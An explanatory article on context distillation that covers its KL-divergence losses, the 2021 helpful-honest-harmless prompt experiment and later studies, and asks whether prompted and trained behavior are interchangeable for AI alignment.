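# Context distillation and whether prompted and trained behavior are interchangeable

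## Prompts, weights and the claim that they are interchangeable

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as it would with a particular prompt, even when the prompt is absent. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2021, using a prompt meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers now use it for task instructions, step-by-step reasoning, lessons from past attempts, and values. Conversely, a well-chosen prompt can often produce behavior that developers would otherwise have to train into the model. This suggests that prompting and training may be the same process. Whether this is true matters to a dispute in AI safety about what happens to a model's values when it gains new abilities after its training has ended.

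### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (often 50,000 to 100,000) a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers show the model the opening of a book, a web page or a program and adjust it to predict the continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this task demands a lot of the model. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, for example, it needs some procedure for long multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some representation of what the characters want.

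The model's weights and context together determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model reads before it answers, which can include a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, examples, documents and the conversation so far. The model uses the weights and context to compute its activations, the intermediate values it produces while processing a particular input.

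Anyone who wants a model to behave differently can therefore change its weights or its context. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training an already trained model. In-context learning is a change in behavior that comes from the context alone, and it is called in-context alignment when the context supplies values for the model to act on. The effects of fine-tuning last, whereas *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) observes that the gains from a prompt disappear when the prompt is removed.

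Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text does not make the prompt's effect permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its context, a model assigns very high probability to 64 coming next. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the list, it will not assign high probability to 64 at the start of a new text, though it will continue the sequence once a text begins counting. If C is the context and X is the text that follows, prompting uses P(X|C), the probability of X given C, while fine-tuning on C shifts P(X), the model's predictions about text in general, toward texts that resemble C.

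### Teacher, student and the distance between them

Context distillation avoids this problem by training on what the prompted model does. The model with the prompt is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. For each question, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token, and training adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar probabilities from the question alone. In classical distillation the two are different models, usually a large one and a small one. In the version Snell and colleagues describe, they start from identical weights, so the student only has to learn the effect of the prompt.

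Training needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens x. P is the reference distribution, whose probabilities weight the terms. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q gives a different number. The forward divergence takes the teacher as reference, and the reverse divergence takes the student. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

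| Answer | Teacher | Student | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.593 | −0.254 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 | +0.122 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 | +0.555 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 nats | 0.42 nats |

Most of the forward divergence comes from answer A, which has a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student. Most of the reverse divergence comes from answer C, for which the opposite is true.

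The two directions can rank two students differently. Suppose a second student puts 0.98 on A and 0.01 on each of the others. Its forward divergence is 0.59, worse than the first student's, because it puts almost no probability on two answers that the teacher gives some of the time. Its reverse divergence is only 0.28, better than the first student's, because nearly all of its probability is on an answer that is also likely under the teacher. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) gives the standard names for these tendencies: forward KL is "mode-covering", because the student must leave some probability wherever the teacher does, and reverse KL is "mode-seeking", because the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers and neglects the rest.

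Askell and colleagues used the forward direction, with the training loss D(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where p₀ is the original model with the context and p_θ is the student without it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the reverse direction in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. They argue that under the forward loss, a student too limited to reproduce the teacher's whole distribution will spread its probability too broadly and may hallucinate.

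Distillation methods also differ in whose text the student trains on. In off-policy distillation, the text comes from the teacher or from a fixed dataset. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a student trained this way will, when writing on its own, produce partial answers that the teacher seldom would, and that it has had no training in how to continue from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text without the prompt, and the teacher, which has the prompt, supplies its own probabilities at each token.

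These choices can decide whether distillation works. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compares two recipes for training a model on the record of its own earlier attempts at a task. Off-policy training with forward KL recovered 96.7 percent of the benefit of having the record in context on one task and 98.4 percent on another, while on-policy training with reverse KL recovered 9.1 and 0.4 percent. The paper hypothesizes that the student, lacking the record, rarely made good decisions, so the teacher had almost none to reinforce. The recipes differed in both the direction of the KL and the source of the text, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap, and Ye and colleagues found that their on-policy method did better on most of their own tasks. Still, when a student fails to match its teacher, the recipe may be at fault, and the failure need not reflect a fundamental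 difference between prompts and weights.

### The argument from interchangeability

Alignment means getting a model to act on the values its developers intend. The ease with which behavior moves between prompt and weights invites the following argument about it:

1. Developers can take values given in a prompt and train them into the weights.
2. A prompt can produce much of the behavior that training produces.
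3. So prompts and training change behavior through one mechanism.
4. A deployed model gains new capabilities through its context, and no training step has reviewed them.
5. So alignment supplied through the context should keep pace with the capabilities gained there.

A single mechanism would explain why behavior can be moved between prompts and weights in both directions, but so might two mechanisms that happen to produce the same behavior. The conclusion that there is only one is therefore an inference to the best explanation.

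Marks and colleagues come close to claiming that prompting and training work by a single mechanism. On their account, pre-training leaves a model able to play a great many characters. Later training acts as evidence about which character the assistant is, making characters who would have given the answers in the training data more probable and the others less so. Whatever the model reads at run time narrows the range of characters further. In support, they cite persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with character traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and in-context examples can all push a model along the same vectors, which they take to suggest that training, like prompting, is a form of conditioning. They are unsure how complete the account is.

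*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a related theory about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In this theory, context and steering both change how strongly the model believes in an underlying concept, context by supplying evidence and steering by altering the prior probability. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the theory supports the argument about training only by analogy. Even in this unified theory, the two interventions change different terms of the equation.

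The last step, from one mechanism to alignment that keeps pace with capabilities, is the subject of an older dispute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, so a system that becomes generally capable falls into what Soares calls an attractor well. Nothing comparable pulls its goals toward those its developers intended. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, quoted at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reality "hits back" at a wrong belief but not at a wrong value. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues similarly that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned".

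Soares relies on the example of human evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproductive success but produced people who use contraception. Quintin Pope's 2023 reply, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, denies that the example has any bearing on AI. Brains learn much faster than evolution does, but for most of history nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once culture let people pass on their knowledge, human capabilities rose suddenly. AI developers do not rely on a weak outer learning process while repeatedly discarding what a much stronger inner one has learned, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to survive the jumps that do occur. Beren Millidge makes the stronger claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how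 to get it. For example, a person can firmly oppose making a super-plague without having any idea how to make one.

In-context learning is hard to fit into Pope's reply because it looks rather like learning within a lifetime. It is fast and happens within a session, and until recently its results were lost when the session ended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that agents with persistent memory can now keep what they conclude. It also points out that developers can curate training environments, but nobody selects what a model encounters in deployment with alignment in mind. Testing doesn't make up for this, because according to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, current evaluations examine the system as released, while its behavior keeps changing within each context and across sessions.

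Interchangeability would help here, because if values in the context have the same effect as values in the weights, developers can instill alignment through the same fast channel that brings new skills. If a prompt only imitates trained values on familiar questions, the model may gain the skills without the values. Even if prompting and training work through a single mechanism, the conclusion does not quite follow. Soares and Yudkowsky could accept that and still hold that contact with reality corrects a model's mistaken beliefs, whatever their source, but not its values. The argument also needs the premise that the mechanism generalizes values to new situations as well as it generalizes skills.

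If prompts and weights are interchangeable, the limits of training may apply to prompting too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares training a model on aligned documents with training it on misaligned ones during midtraining, a phase between pre-training and the final training of an assistant. The two versions differed on tests close to the training material but scored about the same on more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI calls these early negative results and hopes other kinds of midtraining will work better. The results concern weights and are not direct evidence about prompts, but anyone who thinks the two work alike has some reason to expect prompted values to fade in the same way.

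### Three senses of "the same"

"Prompting and training are the same" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The weakest is an output match, in which the prompted model and the trained model give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to the same questions. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports the kind of result that supports a match, after changing a model's weights to stand in for the phrase "Let's think step by step" on grade-school word problems. The unedited model solved 40.8 percent of held-out problems without the phrase and 59.0 percent with it. The edited model solved 59.1 percent without the phrase, and adding the phrase made no real difference (58.4 percent). Equal scores don't quite show an output match, since the two models might be solving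 different problems. A class of inputs on which their answers differ would be evidence against a match, and such inputs are most likely to be very unlike the questions used in training.

A stronger claim is that the two models match internally, meaning that they also compute their answers through the same activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that this needs its own test because similar outputs can come from different activations. Different outputs do, as a rule, mean that the models differ somewhere inside. A tester also has to decide in advance what counts as the same, because two sets of activations may look unrelated until one is rotated to align with the other. Evidence for an internal match would include finding that a prompt and a round of training move a model along the same persona vector, by similar amounts and with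 similar effects. It would count against a match if a distilled student reached its teacher's answers through different activations. *Learning without training* (2025) shows mathematically that a context has exactly the same effect as a certain weight update, but this doesn't establish an internal match, because the model never computes that update and fine-tuning need not arrive at it.

A learning match concerns the conclusions a model draws from new material. To test for one, researchers can give the model a set of facts, examples or principles, once in its context and once as fine-tuning data, and ask about things the material implies but never states. Drawing the same conclusions both ways favors a match, while a conclusion that appears only one way counts against it, as with the list that stops at 63. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites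 a series of studies in which in-context learning typically generalized more flexibly than changes to the weights, apparently through quite different mechanisms.

Successful context distillation is poor evidence that a model learns the same things from a text in training as it does from that text in a prompt. The student trains on the teacher's answers, which already contain whatever the teacher worked out from the prompt, so the results don't show what the student would have learned from the prompt's text alone. The claim that alignment will keep pace, however, concerns untested situations in which a model must work out for itself what its values require. A direct test would give a model the same statement of principles, once in context and once as training documents, teach it a skill the principles never mention, and compare how it uses the skill in each case.

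## The 2021 experiment with a helpful, honest and harmless prompt

Askell and colleagues arrived at context distillation while testing how far a prompt alone could take a language model toward being helpful, honest and harmless. They wanted a simple baseline to compare with more elaborate methods, such as training on human feedback. The prompt worked better than they had expected, but it was very long, and distillation let them keep its effect without putting it in front of every conversation.

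The seven models in the experiment ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. They had only been pre-trained, apart from some versions with extra training on Python code. A model like this does not consistently act as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer, another question or the rest of a forum page, because all of these follow questions in its training text. A prompt that shows an assistant responding to people makes an assistant's answer by far the most likely continuation.

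### Fourteen invented conversations

Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had written any of its tests. It is about 4,600 words long and is on GitHub in full as jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a paragraph describing an AI that tries to be helpful and honest and admits when it isn't sure, followed by fourteen invented conversations. One person asks whether pasta water needs salt, another wants to flatten a Python dictionary, and a third is worried about three weeks of tingling in one hand. When a user asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant recommends looking it up. It gives its own recollection only after the user says they have no internet access, and it asks them to double-check the facts.

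The assistant doesn't refuse a harmful request in any of the conversations. In the closest case, a user demands to know whether women should be housewives, and the assistant declines to give a verdict and instead describes the United Nations' position on women's rights. So if the prompt makes a model handle harmful requests better, the model can't be copying an example of a refusal. Askell and colleagues attribute such improvements to the "personality" that the conversations give the assistant.

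### Why they did not train on the prompt's text

These models could take in 8,192 tokens at a time. The prompt filled roughly four-fifths of that space, leaving about 1,500 tokens. It also used computing time and memory whenever the model wrote an answer.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would free the space the prompt takes up in the context, but 4,600 words make a tiny training set, and a model trained hard on so little may lose other abilities. Fine-tuning also would not teach the model to act as if the prompt were in its context. Askell and colleagues showed this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. They compare the predictions of a model with the list in its context to a rule of Laplace's, by which the chance of a pattern breaking after n repetitions is about 1/n. After 63 numbers, the chance of anything other than 64 is therefore about 1.6 percent. Models fine-tuned on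 the list did not expect 64 at the start of a text, however confident about counting they became, because the list starts at 1 and does not include 64.

Likewise, fine-tuning on the conversations in the prompt would make a model more likely to bring up pasta water, but the developers wanted a model that behaves as if it had just read those conversations.

### The loss, symbol by symbol

Context distillation trains for that directly, with the forward KL divergence as its loss. In practice the comparison happens one token at a time: at each position in the text, the teacher has the prompt and all the text so far, while the student has only the text so far. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes out the loss with its average over many inputs:

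L = E_x [ D_KL( p_LM(y|t,x) ‖ p_CD(y|x) ) ]

In this notation, t is the prompt, x is an input, y is the output, p_LM is the original model (the teacher), whose weights stay frozen, and p_CD is the distilled model (the student). E_x means the average over inputs. The prompt affects all of the teacher's probabilities, but the student is never trained to predict the prompt itself. Fine-tuning on the prompt differs because it trains the model to predict only the prompt's words.

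The loss is an average over the chosen text only, so a student could match its teacher perfectly on encyclopedia articles and still differ from it on requests for medical advice.

### The recipe

Askell and colleagues took half of their text from the pre-training data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They formatted each Stack Exchange question as the human's turn and the answer as the assistant's, to resemble the way people would use the model. They put the prompt, followed by the marker that opens a new human turn, in front of each text and ran the 52-billion-parameter model on the result.

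The teacher only supplied probabilities for text that people had written, so the method was off-policy. On-policy distillation came later.

The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, too many to store a probability for each one at every position. The team kept the 50 highest log-probabilities and added up everything else into a 51st category. The student's probabilities went into the same 51 categories before the comparison. If r is the share of probability that the teacher gives to the leftover category, then

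full divergence = 51-category divergence + r × (divergence within the leftovers)

The student learns how much total probability to give the rarer tokens, but not how to divide it among them. If the teacher gives these tokens 4 percent of its probability, and the student's division of that share differs from the teacher's by 1 nat, the stored data miss 0.04 nats of the difference between the two models.

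Later work suggests that the leftover category was useful. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model from scratch with a larger one as teacher. Keeping only the top 50 probabilities gave 5 percent of the improvement from using the teacher's full distribution, and adding a leftover category raised this to 59 percent. The missing detail about rare words probably matters less in context distillation when the student starts as a copy of its teacher, because the student already ranks those words in nearly the right order.

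The 52-billion-parameter model taught students of all seven sizes, but only the largest student started as a copy of it. The smaller students learned both the effect of the prompt and the predictions of a much larger model, so either could explain an improvement. The largest student is therefore the clearest test of distilling the prompt, and the one that resembles the later version by Snell and colleagues.

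Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reused the recipe and reported their settings in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained on 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number used in pre-training, in batches of 32 sequences. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, began at one-twentieth of the pre-training rate and fell steadily to zero. Storing the complete distribution for every token would have taken about 23 trillion probabilities, compared with 17.5 billion for the top 50 per token.

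Bai and colleagues also show that the largest student's loss fell to very low values. This is the most direct early evidence that the outputs match, because the loss compares the two models' probabilities rather than only their test scores. But the loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict with or without a prompt. Whether an answer complies with a request or refuses it can depend on its first few words, and a large disagreement there would barely change the average.

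### Scores with the prompt and after distillation

To test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons, some 50 for each of the three and 50 for other behavior. Each has a query with a better and a worse response, and the model passes if it favors the better one. Plain probability would be a poor way to decide, because a long response is always improbable. They used the quantity

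I(a,q) = log [ P(a|q) / P(a) ]

which measures how much the query q raises the probability of the response a. Suppose a short response has probability 10⁻⁵ by itself and 10⁻⁴ after the query, while a long one goes from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁰. The short response is still far more probable, but the query has made it only 10 times likelier and the long one 100,000 times likelier, so the long one wins.

The prompt raised accuracy on these comparisons and made it increase faster with model size. Scores rose in the harm category too, despite the missing refusals. The models did best on honesty, which the team found ironic because the same models made things up freely in conversation. Distillation also worked well here, and the paper reports that it did about as well as prompting on many but not all of the tests overall.

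On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distilled prompt slightly improved the largest models. The test's designers had chosen questions on which larger models would do worse, so even a small gain was encouraging. This comparison was with plain models, so it doesn't show whether distillation preserved the prompt's own effect. The team also found that a prompt made of a few TruthfulQA questions helped much more than their own. A repeat with current models would be harder to interpret, because *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) detected 47 percent of the test online, and newer models may have trained on it.

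The toxicity test compared models with no intervention, with the prompt, and with distillation. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labeled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the results. Without any intervention, toxicity rose with model size. The prompt and distillation both reduced it, by similar amounts in the large models. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large only at around 12 billion parameters.

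The prompt may not account for all of that reduction. The plain models continued the sentence directly, but for the prompted and distilled models, the team put the same opening inside a short exchange in which a user asks for help completing it "to say something non-toxic" and the assistant agrees. That explicit request may explain some of the improvement over the plain models. The similarity between the prompted and distilled models is better supported, because both were given the same exchange. The team did catch a similar problem. Letting the models go on to write the human's reply, usually a cheerful thank-you, lowered measured toxicity by more than either intervention had, so the team blocked such replies.

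A prompt can also make a model worse at other things, which alignment researchers call an alignment tax. The team checked for this with Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Both the prompt and distillation lowered scores a little at every model size. Tidying the spacing and punctuation of the passages changed scores much more. The team also tested the prompt, but not distillation, on two tests of Python programming, using the models with extra code training. The prompt hurt the smaller models and helped the two largest.

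Matching benchmark scores are weak evidence of a prompt's effect under adversarial use. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people try to provoke models of the same family into giving harmful answers. Models with the full prompt resisted no better than models with a single example conversation.

### What human raters noticed

Paid raters also held conversations in which two models each answered every message, and chose the more helpful and honest response. The answers appeared in random order and at the slower model's speed, so that raters could not use speed to tell the models apart. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 choices. They report that raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 percent of the time, though their table of win rates implies 54 percent at both model sizes tested.

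| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, distilled | 13 billion, full prompt | 46% |
| 52 billion, distilled | 52 billion, full prompt | 46% |
| 13 billion, one-conversation prompt | 13 billion, full prompt | 44% |
| 52 billion, one-conversation prompt | 52 billion, full prompt | 47% |
| 13 billion, full prompt | 52 billion, full prompt | 45% |

The paper calls the 54–46 split only weak evidence that distillation had made the model worse. In the last row of the table, raters preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size only 55 percent of the time. The team did not believe these two models were nearly equal and blamed the raters, who had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If such raters could hardly tell 13 billion parameters from 52 billion, the 54–46 split could also understate the difference between the prompted and distilled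 models.

Chance could also explain some of it. If 6,000 choices were spread evenly over the 14 pairings in the full table, each pairing would get about 430, giving its win rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

A model prompted with a single example conversation did roughly as well against the fully prompted model as the distilled model did. The team could not include a model with no prompt, because it would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation. So we can't tell from the ratings how much of the distilled model's performance came from the values in the prompt and how much from learning to take turns and stop.

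### Distillation against fine-tuning on the prompt

A model fine-tuned on the prompt did worse than a distilled one on the comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as expected from the counting experiment. But when Askell and colleagues gave both models a short prompt, most of distillation's advantage disappeared. Two example conversations were enough to improve the fine-tuned model's scores.

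The counting example suggests an explanation. The model fine-tuned on the list could continue counting once a text had begun to count, but it had no cue to start at 64. Likewise, a model fine-tuned on the 14 conversations may have learned how that sort of assistant behaves and need only a cue that the current text is a similar conversation. Distillation makes the behavior the default, so the model doesn't need a cue.

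This result suggests that distillation added less than it had appeared to. Prompting and distillation could each produce most of the assistant's behavior on these tests, at least when a short context elicited it. The result also slightly weakens the contrast between conditioning and fine-tuning, since a little conditioning made up for much of what fine-tuning had missed. However, the test used about 200 multiple-choice items, and the prompt contained no principle from which a model had to draw a new conclusion. The test therefore cannot settle whether a model learns the same lessons from a text in its context as from the same text in training.

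### A starting point for human feedback

Bai and colleagues used the distilled model as the starting point for an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose between pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training rewards the assistant for answers that the preference model scores highly. The method needs a passable assistant to begin with, because people cannot give useful feedback on a model that starts writing a forum page instead of answering.

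At the start of the project, the distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available. Crowdworkers talked to it and produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke it and picked the worse of its two answers. Reinforcement learning also started from distilled models. The reward included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, although according to the paper this penalty may have been unnecessary. The prompt's fourteen conversations, which were written in an ad hoc way, thus influenced both the feedback that people gave and the weights from which reinforcement learning started.

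The preference model, which was trained later, chose the better response in 86 percent of the 2021 comparisons, far more often than the plain, prompted or distilled models. Bai and colleagues contrast their method with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which fine-tuned a model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and describe context distillation as "much more like simple prompting". They group it with prompting, even though it changes the model's weights, because they report that the distilled model performed similarly to the prompted one. They did not examine whether the two models computed their answers in the same way.

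The conditions were also about as favorable as they could be. The model was fresh from pre-training, so it had no trained assistant character for the prompt to contradict and no earlier training in how to answer people for distillation to override. AI companies now distill values into models that have had far more training. Askell and colleagues had warned that prompt design might not carry over as straightforwardly to models trained with a mixture of methods, including reinforcement learning.

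## Later experiments with instructions, reasoning and experience

Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt that gave a model a certain character. In 2022, Snell and colleagues asked whether the same procedure could teach a model to follow task instructions, learn from examples and do arithmetic. Later researchers distilled facts from documents, as well as notes that models had written about their own attempts at problems. The trained models have usually kept most of the prompt's benefit, and some have scored higher than the prompted models they imitated.

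### Instructions, examples and sums

For this method, the developer supplies raw inputs, such as movie reviews or addition problems, along with two templates and an answer extractor. The teacher template surrounds each input with whatever might help, such as instructions, solved examples or a request to work step by step. The student template surrounds the same input with much less, or with nothing. The answer extractor removes any part of the teacher's output that the student should not copy. For an addition problem, for example, the teacher writes out its working and then the answer. The extractor deletes the working, and the student learns to go straight from the problem to the answer.

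Training then maximizes

E_x E_y [ log P_student( f(y) | T_S(x) ) ]

where x is an input, y is the teacher's full output, f is the extractor and T_S is the student template. Training on one sampled answer at a time would ignore the probabilities that the teacher gave to other answers. Snell and colleagues therefore minimized the KL divergence at each token, and saved memory by estimating the teacher's distribution from 100 samples. Askell and colleagues' method is the special case in which the student template adds nothing and the extractor removes nothing.

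In the test with instructions, the teacher read a task description with two good and two bad example answers, while the student read only the input. Before distillation, the student had no information about which task to do, and it scored 9.0 across ten tasks on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Distillation raised its score to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student therefore gained about three-quarters of the instructions' benefit while reading one-eleventh as many tokens.

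Another test shows that two students can score about the same on ordinary inputs even when one of them mostly ignores its instructions. Snell and colleagues gave four tasks numeric labels, so that "[0]" might mean "classify the sentiment", and distilled the instructions into the labels. They trained one student with each label paired only with its own kind of input, and another with the inputs mixed across labels. When the label and input matched, the two students scored 68 and 70 percent. When they didn't match, a student that followed the label should have done badly at the task the input suggested. The student from the mixed training scored 16 percent on that task, but the other scored 61 percent, because it had mostly learned to recognize the input and ignore the label.

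Snell and colleagues also compared distillation with fine-tuning on the same examples. The task was to turn an English question about a database into an SQL query. With four solved examples in its context, the teacher got 27.7 percent right. A student that had distilled those examples got 22.1 percent, and a model fine-tuned on them directly got 13.4 percent. With eight examples, the student nearly matched the teacher, scoring 27.9 percent to the teacher's 28.2, while the fine-tuned model scored 18.9 percent.

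For addition, the researchers first used 500 worked sums to teach a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its working. This teacher solved 93 percent of eight-digit problems when it wrote out its working. The student, which had to answer without any working, went from 0 to 95 percent. Two other ways of training on the same worked sums reached only 72 and 61 percent. The effect was weaker in a much larger model. Its accuracy when answering directly rose from 1 to 17 percent on eight-digit problems, and from 17 to 30 percent on simple word problems that required addition, although the training included no word problems.

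The addition result is the clearest early case of a student matching its teacher's outputs without matching its internal computation. The teacher generates dozens of intermediate tokens and uses them to reach its answer. The student generates none, so it must compute the sum differently. This shows that training can produce the same answers through a different computation when the teacher's method is unavailable. It doesn't prove that a student also computes differently after distilling a persona or an instruction, because in those cases the teacher writes no intermediate steps.

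### Partly distilled prompts

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) applied distillation to a wider range of prompts on Meta's Llama 3. The prompted model wrote answers to a set of questions, and the student minimized the forward KL divergence on those answers. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to the existing ones. For some prompts, training took as little as five minutes.

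When the prompt contained solved examples, the student without it came within 1.4 percentage points of the original model with it on each of six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense. The effects of prompts that gave the model an unusual instruction were harder to reproduce exactly, and the students came within 8 percent on those.

Bhargava and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the prompted model and the student assigned to whole answers. The prompt told the model always to be sad, and the questions came from outside the training data. After training, the two sets of log-probabilities agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is better evidence than equal scores that the outputs match, though it covers only one simple prompt and one type of question.

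Bhargava and colleagues could also get a partial effect by stopping training early, which they call half-baking. The measured negativity of the answers rose smoothly during training, from the level of the plain model to that of the prompted one. They report that a half-trained model consistently gave moderately sad answers, rather than cheerful answers half the time and miserable ones the other half. Either pattern could produce the same rising average, so the claim depends on their reading of the answers. If they are right, training can set the strength of a trait more finely than most rewording of a prompt can.

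Partial training worked less well for facts. A model can coherently act moderately sad, but it is unclear what it would mean to half-know that someone was arrested. The team distilled two news reports about the arrest and release of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, both more recent than the model's training data. The student scored 77.5 percent on 20 questions about them, compared with 80 percent for the model with both reports in its context and 5 percent for the model with neither. But when the team stopped training early, models sometimes made up related details.

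### Facts from documents

Snell and colleagues had already found that distillation can worsen a model's tendency to apply a new fact too broadly. They distilled prompts that each stated one altered fact and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. On paraphrased questions about the altered facts, the student preferred the new answer 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for its teacher. On questions about neighboring facts that should not have changed, accuracy was 80 percent before distillation, 58 percent for the teacher, and 48 percent for the student.

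In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) distilled whole collections of documents. A model read a passage, wrote questions about it and answered them. The teacher, with the passage in its prompt, then computed probabilities for every token of each answer, and the student trained to match them without the passage.

They sampled the answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, so some answers contained mistakes. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student would have learned those mistakes. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's prediction of what comes next at each point in the answer, so it can learn to recover from a wrong word. More varied answers helped distillation and hurt ordinary fine-tuning.

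The tests used about 200 documents and 1,000 questions from each of four sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training questions but treated the model's sampled answers as the only correct ones. In retrieval, software searched the documents and put the seven most relevant into the prompt of a model with no extra training.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
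|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |

Distillation beat fine-tuning by 5 to 10 points and came within 3 points of retrieval in every case. Training only on the documents' text did far worse, at 31 to 63 percent depending on the source. One would expect this from the 2021 counting example.

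However, a student that matches retrieval may still do worse than a model prompted with the right passage. The teacher always had that passage during training, while the search sometimes returned the wrong one, especially for Reddit posts that resembled one another.

Retrieval kept a clearer lead on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from different passages. The original Llama-3-8B scored 53.0 percent without retrieval and 79.5 percent with it. Fine-tuning reached 68.9 percent, and the best distilled version reached 73.7 percent. Combining distillation with retrieval worked best, at 82.1 percent. Each training question had concerned a single passage, so the distilled model had to connect facts across passages itself. It managed this for many questions, but a model that could read the passages side by side did better.

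Both kinds of training damaged other knowledge. Average accuracy on six subjects from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 38.3 percent to 34.0 percent after distillation and 31.9 percent after fine-tuning. Kujanpää and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in unrelated instructions and training the student to respond to them as it had originally. Adding more training questions as well brought the score back to 37.9 percent.

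### On-policy context distillation

All of these experiments were off-policy. In the on-policy method of Ye and colleagues (2026), each training step goes as follows:

1. The student reads a question without the context and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the context, the question and the student's answer, and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer.
3. The software computes the reverse KL divergence at each position and averages over the answer.
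4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average, and the updated student answers the next batch of questions.

The loss is

L = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

The context is c, the question is x, and the student's answer is y, which has |y| tokens. The student is π_θ and the teacher is π_T. Both models receive y_<t, the part of the answer before position t, as input. Training generally moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. In practice, the sum at each position covers only the 256 tokens with the highest probability under the student.

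The teacher can judge text without writing any. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one, particularly when it has a worked solution or an error message. This explains how a model can learn from a teacher with the same weights. Keeping the teacher's weights fixed also matters. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 53.9 percent with a frozen teacher and 18.8 percent when the teacher changed along with the student.

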